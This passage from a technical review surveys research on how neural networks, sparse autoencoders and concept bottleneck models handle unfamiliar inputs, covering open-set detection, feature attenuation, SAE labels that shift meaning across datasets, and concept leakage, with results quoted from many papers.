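### Training on more classes

If detection depends on familiar features, a network with a richer set of them should detect new objects better. Dietterich and Guyer tested this on CIFAR-100. They chose 10 of its 100 classes as known and 10 as new, then trained one network on the 10 known classes alone and another on those plus the remaining 80. Both detectors used only the logits of the 10 known classes. Training on the additional classes raised the average AUROC over five random splits from 0.757 to 0.886.

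The features had become more specialised. By the researchers' threshold, every feature in the network trained on 10 classes responded to at least 20% of the known pictures. In the other network, five features responded to 2% or fewer. But new objects still activated fewer features than known ones did, and a detector based on distance between activations reached only 0.588. Dietterich and Guyer compare this limitation to a 1970 experiment in which Blakemore and Cooper raised kittens surrounded by only vertical or only horizontal lines. The kittens later barely responded to lines in the other direction.

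The 80 extra classes had labels, so the network had to learn to tell them apart. Some other methods use extra pictures only as examples of "unknown" and train the network to respond weakly to them. Van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, found that this works well on small benchmarks but can fail on ImageNet. When the "unknown" pictures resemble some of the known classes, the activations for those classes shrink as well, and the network loses information that distinguished them. Later processing of the activations cannot recover that information, so less of it would be available for an inventory built on such a network.

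Giving the unknown pictures an output class of their own avoided this collapse. But Li and colleagues show that such a class can be narrow. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network then classified bottles and cans as "other", but it often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

### Hidden objects and mixed scenes

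A detector that responds to missing features will also react when something hides them. Dietterich and Guyer used the blurred PASCAL objects as an extreme case. The AUROC was 0.67 with sharp pictures of both known and new objects, but fell to 0.54, barely better than guessing, when they blurred the known objects. A concept-based explanation of a half-hidden police van might have low scores for the same reason, even though every concept in the picture is on the list.

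Dietterich and Guyer also point out the opposite failure, though they don't test it. If a picture contains a familiar object beside a new one, the familiar object activates its usual features, the highest logit stays high, and the detector misses the new object. For the police van with something unlisted on its roof, the explanation can correctly report the tyres and the police logo but omit the object on the roof. They suggest finding the separate objects first and scoring each one alone, which would help only if the object finder picks out things it has no category for.

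Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, try to measure the new content itself. They treat it as the part of the picture that the network's computation leaves unexplained. For this they use a B-cos network, a design whose whole computation for a given picture x reduces to one linear map. The weights of that map can be laid over the picture to show which content contributed to the output. If θ(x) stands for these weights, the novelty score is

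novelty = 1 − cos(angle between θ(x) and x)

The score is high when the weights line up poorly with the picture, which suggests that much of the picture played no part in the output. The score resembles the residual of a concept inventory, but it compares the computation with the picture rather than the concepts with the activation. It could therefore reveal something in the picture that never reached the activation.

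Sivaprasad and Fritz add this score to a familiarity score, which measures the distance to the nearest activations from normal pictures. On three benchmarks, the combination missed about 40% fewer anomalies, although they used the right answers to set the detection thresholds. It raised detection performance from 0.78 to 0.91 with dogs as the normal class and wolves as the anomaly, but left it at 0.83 with trucks and pickup trucks.

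Networks also ignore much of an ordinary picture, such as a cluttered background, so a high novelty score doesn't necessarily mean that anything is new. The method requires a B-cos network. It can mark a scratch or a dent on a product, but it doesn't name the defect.

### Features that the last layer ignores

A network may respond to something new without that response affecting the predicted class. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that familiarity-based detectors miss this evidence. Training a network to tell the known classes apart gives each class small weights on many features that matter for other classes, which attenuates those features, or almost removes them from the class's logit. In the networks the researchers examined, every feature had a large weight for at least one class and a small weight for others. A new input often activates the attenuated features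 in unusual ways, but the logit barely changes.

Their attenuation hypothesis is that a good detector needs the features both before and after weighting. Before weighting, they are the activation F. After weighting for class j, they are

Hⱼ = F ⊙ Wⱼ

where Wⱼ holds the class's weights, ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and the sum of the entries of Hⱼ gives the logit, apart from a constant. In the toy layer, an attribution could correctly omit input A's activation of 4 on the third unit when that unit had zero weight. But the 4 is also the clearest sign that the input is unusual.

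COSTARR joins F and Hⱼ into one vector and measures its cosine similarity to the average vector for the predicted class. It then multiplies this similarity by a rescaled logit. For one ImageNet class in a large image classifier, the average logit was 8.96 for pictures of that class and 8.14 for new pictures that the network confidently assigned to it. The average COSTARR scores were much further apart, at 0.647 and 0.369.

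The researchers tested COSTARR on five networks with a mixture of known and new pictures, counting rejection as the right answer for the new ones. On NINCO, a collection designed to contain no ImageNet classes, COSTARR reached 69% accuracy with ResNet50, compared with 64% for the largest-logit method. With Hiera-H, a more recent network, COSTARR reached 79%, compared with 72% for the largest-logit method.

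The evidence that the method needs both kinds of features is weaker. On a related measure, the full method scored 0.699 for ResNet50 on NINCO, and a version using only the features before weighting scored 0.681. For Hiera-H, the scores were 0.812 and 0.809. Most of the benefit seems to come from comparing the activation with what is normal for the predicted class, which a concept-based method could also do.

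That comparison is safer than checking for weak activity. Rabinowitz and colleagues see no consistent pattern in earlier work, where some studies found smaller activations for new inputs and another found larger ones. The drop from 10 active features to 6 in the CIFAR-10 experiment may therefore not carry over to other networks.

The advantage also didn't carry over to text in *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP* (2026), where Yang, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, to sort research abstracts by subject. They held out 44 of the 176 subjects as unknown. With BERT, COSTARR reached 31.9% accuracy, the same as using the largest logit. No method exceeded 40% with either model, whereas BERT had reached 75% in an earlier trial with only eight categories, so the task may have been too hard to reveal a difference.

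### Rangoli, microscopy and sleeping cats

COSTARR can use only information still present in the activation. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) examined how consistently two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet50 and the smaller MobileNetV2, represent things outside their classes, such as rangoli and microscopy images. For each kind of image, they averaged the activations of 100 examples in the layer before the output. Activations for individual rangoli and microscopy images differed from their kind's average much more than those for cats, dogs and cars did.

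The classifiers predicted scattered labels for the rangoli and microscopy pictures. ResNet50's most common label covered 22% of the rangoli pictures and 15% of the microscopy pictures, while MobileNetV2's covered 14% and 12%. The five most common labels together covered 37–63% of these pictures, compared with 89–99% for cats, dogs and cars. But the researchers had merged ImageNet's many labels for breeds and car types into broader groups before counting, and rangoli has no such group. Part of the gap in labels therefore comes from the counting method, though this doesn't affect the result for activations.

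Networks can also barely register differences within a familiar class. The typical pattern for sleeping cats fitted standing cats almost as well, but the pattern for Indian roads fitted Turkish roads noticeably worse than other Indian roads. A concept inventory for these classifiers might have trouble with "sleeping", even though a person would see the difference at once.

Ponde and colleagues call their findings indicative, not conclusive. An important limit is that their measure compares whole activation patterns, while a concept needs only one direction. Rangoli pictures could differ in hundreds of features and still share a direction that a concept vector could use. The same limit applies to their result on text. In BERT and in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, hateful tweets and other political tweets were about as far from each other as from tweets of their own kind, but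 there could still be a usable direction for "hateful".

### A more direct test

Li and colleagues looked for a single direction in a layer's activations that separates new pictures from known ones. They trained a linear classifier on activations from both groups, labeled as known or new, and tested it on further pictures from the same two groups. A real detector would not have labeled examples of the new pictures in advance. If even this classifier fails, the layer probably has no such direction.

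For networks trained on ImageNet, the classifier made many errors on a difficult set of new classes. Error fell only slowly as networks grew larger. The largest, a version of DINOv2 trained on a huge collection of unlabeled internet images, still had an error (one minus the AUROC) of over 5%. Li and colleagues overstate the result when they call this error irreducible, because a non-linear classifier or an earlier layer might separate the pictures better. But the limit does hold for an inventory of linear directions in the layer the classifier used.

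Much of the error in existing detectors arose instead because nobody could tell beforehand which directions to use. When the researchers restricted a distance-based detector to a small set of directions, chosen with knowledge of the new pictures, its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of new pictures made detection worse on others. The networks had often registered the new content, so these cases are gaps in the concept inventory rather than in the network. The results don't show whether a sparse autoencoder trained on the same network already has a feature for that content.

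A detector can also fail on something the network represents well. Li and colleagues found that logit-based detectors did little better than guessing on pictures of striped textures from outside ImageNet, even though "striped" is a standard example of a concept with a usable direction in ImageNet classifiers.

### Large pretrained networks and the choice of layer

A network trained on a broad range of images encodes far more than one trained only to classify cats and trucks. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tested 15 pretrained vision models on 18 datasets by training linear classifiers on their activations, leaving the models themselves unchanged. For four models of about 300 million parameters each, accuracy on satellite images was 97–98% at the last layer. On sketches, accuracy was 45% for the model trained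 with class labels and 74–79% for the three trained without them. The models' training images also differed, so the use of labels may not fully explain the gap.

These models therefore have directions for many categories that nobody trained them to predict. However, not all of the 18 datasets are new to them. Odonnat and colleagues note that pretraining data typically includes the flower and pet pictures, on which most models did very well.

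On RxRx1, a collection of microscope images of cells, the same four models reached only 2–5%. The task is to identify which of more than a thousand genetic treatments the cells received, so these scores are far better than chance but much too low to name the treatments reliably. Large models narrow the network gap, but they can still fail to register specialised content.

Some of the missing information is present elsewhere in the network. For DINOv2 on RxRx1, measuring at the best point instead of the last layer raised accuracy from 4.8% to 10.2%. The gains were larger on harder datasets. When the researchers corrupted photographs more severely, the best point moved to earlier layers. They used test results to choose these points, so someone facing an unknown input should expect smaller gains.

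One explanation is that later layers discard differences that don't help with the training task. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) describes this as the tunnel effect. The early layers make the classes separable, and the later layers, which form the tunnel, compress the result. In the experiments that led to the idea, accuracy on the training classes kept rising with each layer, while accuracy on unfamiliar classes fell quickly once the tunnel began.

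The same compression can make new inputs easier to detect. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) compared the layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers that packed each known class into a tighter cluster were better at detecting new classes (a correlation of 0.77) but worse at providing features for recognising them (−0.60). The researchers propose training a network with one part that compresses its features for detection and another that keeps them varied for recognition.

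The best layer for a concept inventory depends on what the inventory is for. At the last layer, concept contributions add up to the logit, and tight clusters can make a new input easier to flag. An earlier layer may offer more directions for naming what is new, but it is harder to work out how those directions affect the output. A linear classifier can also find information that the network never uses, so finding a new concept this way isn't by itself evidence that the concept influenced the decision.

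## Sparse autoencoders applied outside their training data

Even if a network has a usable direction for something new, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on that network may have no feature for it. The SAE may also respond with a feature that stood for something else in its training data. Both problems follow from what the training minimises, which for a ReLU SAE is

loss = average over training activations of (‖h − Dc‖² + λ × sum of the entries of c)

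Here λ sets the weight of the penalty on large feature values. The loss averages only over training activations, so two SAEs that agree on all of them have the same loss, however much they disagree on other activations.

Suppose the third unit in the toy layer is zero in every training activation, and the encoder computes "dirt" with weights (1, 0, w). The value of w has no effect on the loss, so gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value. If a spacesuit produces the activation (0, 0, 2), "dirt" scores 0 when w is 0, but 2 when w is 1, as much as real dirt did in input B. Few units in a real layer are always zero, but some directions vary so little in the training data that training hardly constrains how the SAE responds to them.

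### Separating a concept and enclosing it

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of inputs, such as all pictures of a tench (a freshwater fish), and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it. A group of features separates a concept if the inputs in the data that activate every feature in the group are exactly those in the concept. The group approximates the concept if the same holds, up to a small error, across the whole activation space, including regions that contain no data. An explanation of an unfamiliar input depends on approximation, because the input may fall in one of those regions.

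In a ReLU SAE, each feature is active on half of the space, and a group of features covers the region where their halves overlap. A few features can separate a concept from the rest of the data, but enclosing a region on every side takes more boundaries than there are dimensions. In a plane, for example, it takes at least three. The image activations in these experiments had 768 dimensions, so a closed region would need at least 769 features, and the researchers combined at most 20. Each of their ReLU regions therefore extends without limit in some direction, like the "dog" region that included a raccoon in Scheirer and colleagues' account of open space.

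Adding features may reduce the error only slowly when a concept spans many dimensions. For a concept that fills a smooth, rounded region in r dimensions, Zhang and colleagues prove that m well-chosen features can reduce the error to a constant times m^(−2/(r−1)). Doubling the number of features halves this bound in three dimensions but lowers it by only about 0.2% in 768 dimensions.

How much this matters depends on where the activations of unfamiliar inputs fall. The researchers generated artificial activations that matched real ones in length and angle to the average activation but otherwise pointed in random directions. When these made up 20% of the test, only 2.2% of them fell inside the regions selected for the classes of Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

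That figure is reassuring, but random directions are probably easier to exclude than real pictures that resemble a known class. Giving the artificial points more weight when choosing features also raised the error on real images, from 0.041 to 0.066 for ReLU SAEs and from 0.019 to 0.049 for Top-K SAEs.

Some information is hard to recover from SAE features, even on these ten familiar classes. Zhang and colleagues measured this with F1, which is high only if a detector finds most members of a class and raises few false alarms. A linear classifier on the original activations of the vision model DINOv3 reached an F1 of 0.998. The best combinations of features reached 0.897 for Top-K SAEs and 0.752 for ReLU SAEs.

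The paper cautions that the methods did not have equal supervision. The linear classifier learned its weights from the class labels and was scored on its training images. The SAEs learned their features without labels, and the labels were used only to choose among those features. A fairer comparison might therefore show a smaller gap. Still, a class that is easy to find in the network's activations can evidently be hard to express in the SAE's features.

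### A test of whether the dictionary still fits

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that features must satisfy to be optimal for a given dataset. One condition is that no feature may be active only when another feature is active.

Suppose a "labrador" feature is active only together with a "dog" feature, their directions are at right angles, and each has the value 1 for a labrador. The penalty applies to the sum of these values, which is 2. If the "labrador" direction instead lies on the diagonal between the two, that feature alone reconstructs the labrador just as well with a value of 1.41. "Dog" can then stay off and the penalty is lower, so the original pair was not optimal. If "labrador" were sometimes active without "dog", the diagonal direction would reconstruct those cases badly, and the original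 pair could be optimal.

SAE labels can also be inaccurate on familiar data. Once labradors have their own feature, the "dog" feature is off for them, so its accurate label would be "dog of a breed without its own feature". A reader can't infer from an inactive "dog" feature that the input contains no dog.

For two features, a "parent" such as "dog" and a "child" such as "labrador", the condition is

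1 − cos θ ≤ (child's highest value while the parent is off) / (child's average value)

where θ is the angle between their directions. If the child is never active while the parent is off, the right-hand side is zero, and the condition fails unless the two directions are identical.

Dorrell checked this on an SAE with 24,576 features, trained on GPT-2 small's activations on English web pages. About 3,700 features were active often enough on such pages to test, which gives some 14 million ordered pairs. No pair violated the condition on these pages or on English Wikipedia, but some did on French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code.

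In the French and German cases, the parents were features that mark foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". The children were ordinary grammar features, such as one for "as" and "like". The two kinds of feature hardly overlap in English. One grammar feature was active on 2,129 tokens (words or word fragments), and the foreign-word feature was off for 2,115 of them. In French, the foreign-word feature is active so widely that the grammar feature is never active without it.

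A violation is good evidence that the dictionary no longer fits, but a clean result means little. The formula uses the child's highest value, so a single token with the child on and the parent off can be enough to pass. Dorrell also applied the SAE, which came from layer 8, to other layers of GPT-2:

| Layer | Variance left unexplained | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 146 |
| 6 | 47% | 22 |
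| 7 | 30% | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 14% | 0 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 |

At layer 10, the SAE's reconstruction was worse than always predicting the average activation, yet only three pairs violated the condition. At layers 7 and 9, the SAE left about twice as much variance unexplained as at layer 8, and no pair violated the condition.

The test also needs a batch of inputs, because it depends on how features occur together. It could warn someone about to use a web-text SAE on a collection of French documents, but not someone with one strange sentence. Dorrell derives the condition for an ideal dictionary with the best possible scores, but a real SAE's trained encoder only approximates those scores.

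A second condition concerns the residual. Code failed this condition too, narrowly for the main SAE and clearly for a smaller one with 768 features, while French and German passed. A check on the residual alone would therefore have missed the problem with French text, where the features behaved abnormally even though, by this measure, the SAE had not left out anything it should have captured.

### Labels that change meaning

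One of the violating features in Python code activates for islands and beaches on English web pages, as in "Sapelo Island". In code, it activates inside nested indentation. Someone using this SAE to explain how GPT-2 processes a Python function could therefore find "islands and beaches" among the active concepts.

The feature computes the same weighted sum in both cases, but different inputs produce activations large enough to switch it on. On web pages, those inputs are about islands and beaches, so a person or a language model looking at the strongest examples would label the feature that way. Zhang and colleagues point out that people interpret a feature through the examples that activate it. The label therefore describes examples from one dataset rather than the direction itself, and it can be accurate for that dataset but false elsewhere.

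Ramaswamy and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about labelled concepts when a different probe dataset changed "ice rink" to "plaything" in the explanation. Their two datasets gave visibly different explanations, but an SAE label usually stays attached to its feature wherever the SAE is used, so the explanation doesn't show that the feature's meaning has shifted.

The foreign-word feature fails less badly. On a French page, its label is still roughly true, but it applies to almost every word, so it no longer helps to distinguish them. Dorrell found the same saturation when applying the SAE to other layers. One feature was active on 6–38% of the tokens near the start of a text at layer 8, but on all of them at layer 6, where it was the parent in 18 of the 22 violations. Such features can take up places in every explanation without adding information.

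Islands and indentation may also share some property, in which case the label is merely too narrow, as "spiders on a spider web" is for a feature that also responds to cracked glass. Zhang and colleagues discuss a similar proposal by Nick Cammarata, who argues that units that seem to respond to unrelated things often detect one coherent pattern. On this view, a unit that responds to both cats and cars detects a shape they share.

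Researchers usually check a label by testing whether it predicts the feature's activity on examples the labeller has not seen. This works only if those examples cover the inputs on which people will use the label. Zhang and colleagues searched SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B for features that mark a token's first letter. The feature that best covered tokens starting with "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", and its real meaning seemed closer to "b near the start". A rule describing the feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, so the label failed without any change of language or subject.

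A sensible precaution is to record the dataset with the label, as in "islands and beaches, in English web text", and to check what activates the feature in the new data before relying on the label. The agreement test that Karmacharya and colleagues ran on images automates this check.

### Concepts that the training data left out

An SAE has a limited number of features, and training uses them for whatever reduces the average loss most. A concept that is rare in the training data contributes little to that average, so it may get no feature even if the network represents it clearly. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, cite an example from *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

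Their remedy is to train SAEs on a narrower subject. They trained SAEs on two Gemma 2 models using about 195,000 medical questions and answers, then compared them with GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs trained on broad text. On medical text, the medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance than GemmaScope SAEs at similar sparsity. A linear map also predicted less of the medical SAEs' reconstruction error, which suggests that they missed fewer directions.

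The features also differed in kind. The clinical SAEs had features for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and fractures of the femur. O'Neill and colleagues' examples from GemmaScope include features for the word "often", forms of "get" and the articles "a" and "an". An explanation of a diagnosis built from features like these could be accurate in every entry but leave out the medical content.

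Some of the improvement may have come from the format of the data. About 183,000 of the examples are multiple-choice questions from one collection of entrance exams, and the researchers put all the examples into a uniform layout. Such repetitive text is easier to reconstruct than clinical notes. The comparison also tested the clinical SAEs only on the kind of data they were trained on, so it doesn't show how they would do on other data, such as legal text, where they would presumably have gaps too.

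A missing concept matters more when it determines the output. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2024 case study by Kissane and colleagues on chat models' refusal of harmful requests. SAEs trained on pretraining text had no features for refusal, while SAEs trained on chat data did, presumably because pretraining text contains few examples of an assistant declining a request. Someone who used the pretraining SAE to find out why a model had refused would see other active features, perhaps for the topic of the request, but none for refusal.

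### New combinations of known concepts

An SAE can also fail when every concept in the input occurred in its training data, but not in that combination. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with artificial activations whose true concepts and directions were known. Each activation mixed a few concepts, and there were more concepts in total than dimensions, as researchers believe is the case in language models. In the simplest version, the training data paired concept 1 with concept 2 and concept 2 with concept 3, and the test paired concept 1 with concept 3.

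The researchers then tested whether a classifier could tell from the concept scores if concept 1 was strongly present. They gave one method the true directions and let it find the best scores for each input separately. The classifier using these scores was right about 97% of the time on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts, so the activations contained the necessary information. Classifiers using SAE scores did not consistently outperform those using the raw activations.

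The failure could come from either the encoder or the dictionary. To find out which, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with the input-by-input solver. This hardly helped, because the dictionary's learned directions were substantially wrong and no method of computing scores could correct for that.

The toy layer shows in simplified form how this can happen. Suppose dirt and ski pants always appear together in training, in equal amounts. An SAE can then reconstruct every training activation with a single feature along the diagonal between the two directions. An input with only dirt, whose activation is (1, 0, 0), scores 0.71 on this feature and leaves a residual of (0.5, −0.5, 0). The explanation therefore includes ski pants that aren't in the input. A better solver would return the same score, because 0.71 is already the best fit this dictionary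 allows.

TimeSAE treats new combinations of concepts mainly as a problem for the encoder and trains the encoder on artificial mixtures. If the dictionary has already merged two concepts, these mixtures can only recombine the merged features.

More training data didn't fix the SAEs' errors, but it did help a method that learns its dictionary by alternating between solving for the scores and updating the directions. With 100 concepts, the correlation between this method's scores and the true ones rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 training examples. With up to 500 concepts, it scored 92% on new combinations, compared with 83% for a classifier on the raw activations. But at 5,000 concepts its directions were mostly wrong too, and language models probably represent far more concepts than that.

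All of these results come from artificial data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested real language models, but only on familiar kinds of text, because no public benchmark withholds combinations of natural-language concepts. On eight classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, average accuracy was 95.8% with the alternating method, 95.6% with the raw activations and 94.6% with a Top-K SAE. This ranking matches the one from the artificial experiments, but the differences are small. How badly SAEs handle new combinations of concepts in real text is still unknown.

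### Evidence that features carry over

Other results are more favourable to SAEs. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for three vision networks on ImageNet photographs. They trained linear classifiers on ordinary ImageNet photographs, using either the network's own activations or the SAE's features, and tested them on pictures of the same classes in other conditions. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, first with the original activations and then with SAE features.

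| Test pictures | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 83.2 → 83.8 | 79.7 → 81.9 | 80.1 → 78.3 |
| New photographs | 75.0 → 75.5 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 68.6 → 66.4 |
| Sketches | 62.2 → 63.4 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 28.8 → 25.4 |
| Deliberately difficult photographs | 58.2 → 61.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 5.0 → 2.6 |
| Artistic renditions | 75.2 → 66.3 | 57.5 → 55.8 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

Olson and colleagues conclude that SAE features improve generalisation to unfamiliar data, but the table supports this only for some conditions. With DINOv2, the features improved accuracy on three of the four shifted sets but lowered it by almost nine points on artistic renditions. Averaged over the four sets, they lowered accuracy slightly for DINOv2 and CLIP, and by three points for ResNet. The authors suggest that ResNet did worse because it was trained only on ImageNet and its activations are less general.

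Still, for DINOv2 and CLIP, classifiers using the features kept most of the accuracy of those using the raw activations. The classifiers were trained on photographs and applied to sketches without retraining, so if most features had changed meaning in sketches, accuracy should have fallen well below that of the raw activations. A change as drastic as the one from islands to indentation is therefore probably not typical when familiar objects appear in a new style.

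The classes in that experiment were all in the SAE's training data. Zhang and colleagues tested a class their SAEs had not seen by removing the tench pictures from Imagenette before training, then looking for features that could detect a tench. A single Top-K feature had reached an F1 of 0.98 when the training data included tench, and the best combination of features still reached 0.80 when it didn't. For ReLU SAEs, the F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.74.

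Features learned from other things can jointly pick out a class that was absent from the SAE's training data. In the ReLU case, 94% of the pictures they selected were tench, but they found only 61% of the tench pictures. Tench was also the easiest of the ten classes to separate in the original activations, so results might be worse for a less distinctive class. The selected features may not respond to the fish itself, since a feature for something that often appears in the same pictures would help just as much.

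The researchers needed labelled tench pictures to find the combination. *PEAK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses examples to select features, but does so to remove concepts from an image generator. The method compares prompts that describe a concept with matching prompts that leave it out, and keeps the features that are strong and persistent only when the concept is present. Fine-tuning the generator to suppress such features cut the number of exposed body parts detected in its images from 582 to 6 on a standard set of prompts. The method never uses the features' labels, so incorrect labels would not affect it.

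The favourable and unfavourable results can both hold because they measure different things. The tench and ImageNet experiments tested whether someone who already has labelled examples can find a weighting or combination of features that tracks a category. Dorrell's feature pairs and the refusal case concern whether each feature, under its existing name, describes the input. A combination can detect most tench even if every feature in it is labelled as something else.

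Someone reading an explanation of an unfamiliar input has only the labels. Given a tench, the SAE trained without tench would show that reader a list of other things, even though its features contain enough information to recognise most tench images. The result is more encouraging for someone who has a few dozen tench pictures and wants to add tench to the concept inventory, because they might be able to use a combination of existing features as the new entry instead of training another SAE.

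## Concept bottleneck models on unfamiliar inputs

In a CBM, people usually choose the concept names before training the model to predict a score for each one. The names should therefore be more reliable than labels attached to SAE features after training. The concept scores also account for the whole logit. But the explanation can still be misleading if there is leakage, where the scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. The final classifier can use that information because it receives only the scores.

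### Odd and even digits

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their model had two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and its classifier used those two scores to decide whether a digit was odd or even. They removed every four and five from the data, so the correct answer to both concepts was always "no". Half of the remaining digits were odd, so a classifier that received only correct answers could do no better than guess, but theirs was right 69% of the time.

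The researchers trained the concept detectors first, froze them, and then trained the final classifier, so nothing in the training encouraged the concept scores to encode whether a digit was odd.

The information reaches the final classifier because a concept score depends on how far an input lies from the detector's boundary. Suppose a 9 scores 0.10 on "is a four" because it looks slightly like one, while a 0 scores 0.01. Both scores mean that there is no four, but the final classifier can set its own threshold at 0.05 and tell the two digits apart. In the experiment, both concept scores correlated with the main direction in which the images varied (−0.72 and −0.67). That direction alone was enough to sort odd from even digits with 86% accuracy. Even meaningless concepts defined by random planes carried useful information, and adding more of them increased the amount.

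An explanation of this model would be arithmetically exact, since the contributions of "four" and "five" add up to the logit, but it would mislead by presenting "four" and "five" as the reasons for a decision about a 9 or a 0.

Leakage can also make up for a missing concept. In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used three independent quantities and a label that was "yes" if at least two of them were positive. The CBM had concepts for only the first two. When exactly one of those is positive, the label depends entirely on the third, so a classifier given the true values of the two concepts reached an AUROC of 0.875. (AUROC is the chance that a random "yes" example scores higher than a random "no" example.) The CBM, whose two parts were trained together this time, reached 0.999. Information about the missing concept had leaked into both of its concept scores, each of which could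 predict that concept with an AUROC of about 0.75.

High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a concept list is complete. The learned classifier also gave the first concept more importance than it really had, so the explanations were wrong about the listed concepts too.

The researchers also gave the model a spare, unnamed slot for whatever the list leaves out, but the slot didn't reliably capture the missing concept and sometimes held information about the two named ones.

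### Soft scores and yes-or-no concepts

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives leakage a formula:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the label, c holds the yes-or-no concepts, ĉ holds the soft scores between 0 and 1, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The formula measures how much the soft scores reduce uncertainty about the label once the yes-or-no answers are known. In the digit experiment, both correct answers are always "no", so uncertainty about whether the digit is odd or even starts at one bit, and any reduction is leakage.

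*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes this concepts-task leakage from interconcept leakage, in which one concept's score contains information about another concept. Interconcept leakage can help a model correct its errors, but it makes individual scores harder to interpret. It also occurred in Mahinpei and colleagues' second experiment, even in a model that had all three concepts.

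Under this formula, rounding every score to "yes" or "no", as hard CBMs do, should remove the leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) uses two artificial datasets whose concepts carry no information about the label. It reports high accuracy with soft scores but, as expected, accuracy near 50% with rounded ones. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* treats CBMs with yes-or-no concepts as free of leakage by definition.

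Mahinpei and colleagues disagree because they found that a moderate number of random yes-or-no concepts also captured a good deal about the images. The two positions are compatible if leakage means only the information that rounding removes. However, Mahinpei and colleagues' broader definition matters more for unfamiliar inputs. Rounding removes the extra information from correct outputs, but a detector can give wrong outputs for kinds of input it wasn't trained on. If a detector for "four" outputs "yes" for most 9s and "no" for most 0s, its rounded outputs still separate the two digits.

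Comparing how well soft concept scores and yes-or-no answers predict the label can help diagnose a poor concept list. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that if the soft scores predict it much better, the concepts may be irrelevant to the task or need refining. The comparison requires a labelled dataset, so it can't show whether a particular input contains something unlisted.

### How GlanceNets reject unfamiliar inputs

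*GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) proposes treating leakage as a problem of unfamiliar inputs. In this account, some properties of the data vary while the model learns its concepts, and others stay fixed. If the two kinds of property are related, as the shapes of different digits are, a concept score that tracks the first kind will also change when the second kind starts to vary. More concept labels don't prevent this, and a score that captures the shape of a 4 more accurately can reveal more about a 9.

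Their model, also called a GlanceNet, was an early CBM with open-set recognition built in. It works in five steps:

1. An encoder turns the image into a short vector. Some of its entries are the named concepts, and the others are unnamed factors.
2. A decoder tries to redraw the image from the whole vector, while the final classifier sees only the named concepts.
3. During training, the model also learns a prototype for each class, a central point around which the class's examples gather.
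4. After training, the model sets its thresholds from the training images. Each class gets a maximum distance from its prototype that keeps 95% of the class's examples. One further threshold, on the error in the redrawn image, keeps 95% of all examples.
5. The model accepts a new image only if it lies within the allowed distance of at least one prototype and the decoder redraws it well enough. If either test fails, the model rejects the image.

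Each test excludes at most 5% of the training images, so the two together keep at least 90%. The distance test limits each class to a bounded region, unlike an ordinary concept detector, which accepts an entire half-space. The second test can reject an image that lands near a prototype by accident. In the paper's illustration, a model trained only on fours and fives rejects a 3 because it lies far from both prototypes, and an 8 because the decoder redraws it badly. This redrawing error differs from the residual r because it compares two images rather than two activations.

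Marconato and colleagues changed the digit experiment so that the other digits really were unfamiliar. The encoder learned from fours and fives alone and then had to encode all the other digits. A simple classifier learned to sort these into odd and even from the two concept scores. The measure of leakage was

leakage = 2 × |accuracy − ½|

which is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect sorting. On this scale, Mahinpei and colleagues' 69% accuracy corresponds to 38%.

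A second test used dSprites, a collection of simple white shapes on a black background. The encoder learned the concepts of shape, size and rotation from pictures with the shape near the centre. The shapes were then moved around the picture, and a classifier was used to predict their position from the concept scores.

| Model | Leakage, digits | Leakage, moving shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | about 28% | 80% |
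| GlanceNet without rejection | about 30% | 98% |
| GlanceNet | about 2% | negligible |

### What the leakage figures measure

These results look better than they are because the researchers gave every rejected image a random label. Random labels are right half the time, which counts as zero leakage, so rejecting images automatically lowers the measured leakage.

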